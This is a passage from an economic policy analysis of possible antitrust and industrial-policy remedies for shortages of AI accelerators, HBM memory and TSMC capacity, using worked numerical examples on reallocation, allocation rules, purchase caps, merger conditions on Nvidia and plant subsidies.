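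None of these inquiries is known to examine Nvidia's commitments to TSMC or the memory makers. Investigators have asked about customers, acquisitions and software, which are also the subjects of the complaints. But the Justice Department can demand the supply contracts, and it may already have them.

### Moving capacity and adding it

The proposed remedies would either change who gets scarce parts or increase the supply. In the next example, buyers want 100 − P accelerators at a price of P thousand dollars, and each accelerator costs $20,000 to make. Memory makers can supply enough memory for 30 accelerators. A dominant vendor gets enough for 24 and a rival gets enough for 6. An authority could transfer memory for 6 accelerators from the dominant vendor to the rival, or the industry could open a plant that supplies memory for 10 more, all of which the dominant vendor takes.

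| | Today | Memory moved to the rival | New plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant vendor's chips | 24 | 18 | 34 |
| Rival's chips | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 40 |
| Price | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| Dominant vendor's profit | 1,200 | 900 | 1,360 |
| Rival's profit | 300 | 600 | 240 |
| Buyers' surplus | 450 | 450 | 800 |

Moving memory transfers a profit of 300 to the rival and does nothing for buyers. The new plant lowers the price even though the dominant vendor takes all of its output. (The profits leave out the cost of the plant, and the vendors would share them with their suppliers.)

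Even if the rival's chips got 10% more computing out of the same memory, moving memory for 6 of them would raise total computing by only 2%. A stronger rival may also develop better chips later, which is probably the best argument for moving capacity during a shortage. The same remedy helps buyers much more once parts are plentiful.

### Banning conditional allocation

The most direct response to the reported complaints would be to bar Nvidia from giving more accelerators to customers who buy its switches or avoid AMD. Makers of competing switches would gain sales, and customers could mix equipment. The number of accelerators would stay the same. Nvidia might raise accelerator prices to recover the lost earnings on switches. It could do so if it charges less than the market would bear, as rental prices suggest.

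Nvidia would still have to ration its chips, and customers can manipulate a neutral rule such as filling the same percentage of every order. If 100 accelerators are available and two customers each want 80, they get 50 each. If one of them orders 160, it gets 67 and the other gets 33. Nvidia would then see inflated demand and might order too much memory. A ban on a few named conditions would be easier to enforce than a rule for the whole allocation, and authorities already have legal grounds for it if they can prove the conditions exist.

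### Limiting how much one buyer may reserve

European authorities have used this remedy for natural gas. The French supplier GDF Suez settled a case in 2009 by agreeing to cut its share of long-term import capacity into France to below 50%, and Germany's E.ON accepted similar limits on pipeline bookings in 2010. Both companies were reserving capacity in their own groups' pipelines.

Capping Nvidia's share of HBM purchases at 50% would have cut its 2025 purchases by more than a quarter. During the shortage, the freed memory would have gone to Google, AMD and Amazon, and total output would have stayed roughly the same. If these rivals had paid the same price, the memory makers' rent would not have changed much, so Nvidia would have borne most of the loss.

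Limiting Nvidia's orders for future years could backfire, because memory makers want a large buyer's guarantee before they build new plants. An authority could reduce that risk by exempting output from new plants for a few years, and by letting Nvidia exceed its limit at short notice when nobody else wants the supply. But the authority would then have to decide which plants Nvidia's money had made possible, and even the supplier may not know for certain.

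### Requiring suppliers to treat vendors equally

Suppose a memory maker sells 70 units to Nvidia at $48 each and 30 to Nvidia's rivals at $56. If a rule required one price and the maker's revenue stayed the same, that price would be $50.40. Rivals would save $168 and Nvidia would pay $168 more. The maker could instead raise Nvidia's price to $56 and keep the extra revenue. The rule would hardly affect TSMC, which already seems to charge every customer about the same.

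When plants are full, getting capacity is a bigger problem than its price. TSMC's refusal of Google's later requests would probably have been lawful under an equal-treatment rule, because Google asked after the capacity was taken and Nvidia had reportedly placed firm orders earlier. European law forbids a dominant company to treat equivalent transactions differently, but a firm order placed a year ahead isn't equivalent to a late request. The rule would also apply only to dominant suppliers. TSMC probably is one, but the largest memory maker had only 50% of HBM in the second quarter of 2026 and may since have lost first place. American law generally lets a company choose its customers.

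An equal-treatment rule would be most useful if it made TSMC publish how it allocates capacity and apply the same deadlines and deposits to all customers. Google and Amazon could then plan around those terms, but a start-up that can't afford the deposit would be no better off.

### Conditions on mergers

Authorities have acted most effectively against Nvidia through merger control. In December 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission sued to block Nvidia's $40 billion purchase of Arm, which licenses processor designs to many of Nvidia's competitors. The agency argued that Nvidia could use Arm to hold those competitors back, and Nvidia abandoned the deal two months later. This was an input-foreclosure case, and the Commission could sue before any harm occurred because merger law allows an authority to act on likely effects.

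Authorities can also approve a deal with conditions. The public Mellanox conditions cover bundling, supply, compatibility with competing hardware, open-source software and the protection of rivals' information, according to EconoTimes' *SAMR Lists Two of Seven Conditions as Confidential in Nvidia’s Mellanox Deal* (2026). They still apply more than six years later. Nvidia has been able to ask for their removal since April 2026, but they remain binding until the regulator agrees. Similar terms for Hugging Face could require the site to support AMD's chips and Google's TPUs as well as it supports Nvidia's. That would protect competition in software and might slowly make smaller developers less dependent on CUDA, but it would not increase the supply of wafers.

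Secret conditions are harder to defend. On 2 December 2026 John Moolenaar, who chairs a US House committee on China, said that Nvidia had promised to keep certain technology outside the United States to win China's approval. Reuters could not establish whether this was one of the two secret conditions. If it was, China's regulator used merger control to serve industrial policy, and competitors could not have checked whether Nvidia complied.

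### Public money for new plants

Akimitsu argues that antitrust can't reach the most concentrated steps of the AI supply chain, because the firms are foreign or state-controlled, and that governments must rely on export controls and industrial policy. This overstates the limits on policing conduct, since the United States fined the South Korean firms Samsung and Hynix for price-fixing in 2005. But Akimitsu is right that antitrust can't change the structure of these markets, because no American or European authority could realistically break up TSMC or make ASML share its technology.

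Akimitsu also expects upstream price rises to matter little, because each input is a small part of the final cost. That is true of TSMC's share, which is less than 7% of the price of a B200, but less so of memory, since Bernstein's forecast would put HBM alone at about 27% of the price of a Rubin accelerator.

The earlier example shows why companies may build too little on their own. The new plant raises the vendors' combined profit by 100 a year and buyers' surplus by 350. If the plant costs 200 a year, it is worth building for the economy as a whole, but the vendors and their suppliers would lose money on it. A subsidy of a little over 100 a year would make it profitable for them, and buyers would gain more than taxpayers spent.

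The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for plants in the United States. TSMC was awarded up to $6.6 billion, about a tenth of the more than $65 billion it then expected its Arizona factories to cost. Micron was awarded up to about $6.2 billion for memory plants. Recipients of large grants must return part of any profits far above their forecasts, which could give taxpayers some of the scarcity rent.

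These awards raise world output only if the companies would otherwise have built less. A TSMC factory in Arizona that replaces one planned for Taiwan is safer from a war or blockade in Taiwan, but it adds no chips. Subsidies could also fail to add output if ASML has sold every EUV lithography machine it can make, because a subsidised plant would then get its machines by outbidding another plant. In that case, public money would do more good if it went to ASML and its suppliers.

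Timing is also a problem, because a memory plant that a government funds in 2027 would probably open around 2030, perhaps into a glut. Companies may therefore want protection against weak demand more than cash. In the earlier example of a plant that costs 100, a vendor persuaded the supplier to build by promising at least 60 if demand was weak. A government could make the same promise, paying 40 in that case and nothing otherwise, an average of 20 at equal odds. It could also require the plant to sell to any chip designer on the same terms.
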